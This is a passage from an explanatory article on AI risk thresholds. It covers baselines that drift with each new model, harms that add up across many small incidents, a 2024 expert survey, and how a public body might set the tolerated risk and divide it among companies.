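The result depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues find that companies differ in whether they compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves with each new model, total risk can exceed the tolerable level even though every model stays within its limit. Suppose each model may add at most 0.02 expected incidents a year to the previous level, and society tolerates a total of 0.10. Starting from zero, five models that each add 0.02 reach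 that total, and a sixth takes it to 0.12. A fixed baseline or a budget for the total would prevent this.

Harms that are too small to count individually can also be serious in total. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten AI incidents. In one, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour at the peak. A single image might not be serious enough to report, but the total clearly was, and it met the criteria only because they grouped incidents with the same cause. California's law, by contrast, sets its limits per incident, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

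For continuing harms with no clear beginning, such as psychological harm from chatbots, Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from finance, where firms monitor their fraud losses and raise an alarm when these exceed a set tolerance. An AI company could do the same with signs of distress among its users, once companies agree on what to count. The alarm would have to respond to the level of harm as well as to sudden changes. Otherwise, a company that started with a high level of harm could stay at that level without triggering it.

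### What experts think of risk thresholds

Researchers from institutions including the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford and the OECD asked experts about thresholds in September and October 2024. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some. These are some of the average scores:

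| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a problem | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a system | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| One risk threshold is enough for all unacceptable risks | −0.67 |

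The experts supported risk thresholds but doubted the estimates behind them, which is close to the position of Koessler and colleagues. Their average score was exactly 0 on whether the unreliable estimates rule out a strict rule, such as a ban on deploying any system over the threshold. That can mean indifference or an even split. They slightly favoured expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis for setting the threshold, with scores of about 0.6 for each.

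Companies may be less supportive of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Experts from outside the private sector tended to agree with this approach, averaging 0.70, while those from the private sector averaged −0.08. This matters because companies currently write most capability thresholds. However, only about a fifth of the experts who gave their sector worked in the private sector, so the −0.08 average is based on few people.

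The survey records opinions from 2024. Schuett and colleagues concede that asking so many questions about thresholds may have suggested to respondents that thresholds are desirable. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Koessler, so the survey isn't a fully independent check on that paper's argument.

### Who sets the tolerance

Companies now decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, usually without giving a figure. Because companies gain most of the revenue while the public bears much of the possible harm, Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set the limit. The experts in the survey strongly opposed leaving thresholds to companies alone (−1.43) and leaned against leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

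European law has moved part of the way towards a risk budget. The AI Act requires measures against systemic risk to be proportionate and to take account of the risk's severity and probability. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out in more detail how developers can meet their duties. Under its second draft, from December 2024, developers were to state the conditions under which they would stop developing or deploying a model because they couldn't keep its risk below "an unacceptable level". The passage that Raman and colleagues quote gives no figure for that level. Such a rule is useful because it makes a company commit itself in advance, but if the company also chooses the level, the public still hasn't decided how much risk to accept. The finished code requires its signatories to identify, assess and reduce systemic risks. According to Gomez and colleagues, it names weapons of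 mass destruction, cyber-attacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control as four areas of high risk.

A public body could workably set the tolerance after consulting widely, with companies estimating the risk of their models and independent assessors checking the estimates. The public can judge whether one additional attack a century is acceptable without understanding neural networks, but it needs to know who would be at risk, since an average can hide a high risk to a few people. Limits on each individual's risk protect against that. US rules for oil and gas facilities are also stricter near schools, hospitals and prisons.

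National regulators also face the problem that a misused AI model can harm people anywhere. US nuclear rules, by contrast, consider people within 1 mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for the risk to society. A government that decides how much AI risk its own companies may impose also decides it for people in other countries, who can't vote in its elections.

Someone also has to divide the tolerated risk among companies. If society tolerates 0.10 serious incidents a year and five companies each keep their own risk at 0.10, the total is 0.50, even if their risks don't interact. A regulator could give each company 0.02 and cut every budget when a sixth arrives, or give each company less and keep some in reserve for newcomers. Companies could perhaps trade parts of their budgets, as factories trade pollution permits. A company that sold part of its budget would have to prove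 that its risk had fallen, which it could rarely do with estimates that span several orders of magnitude.
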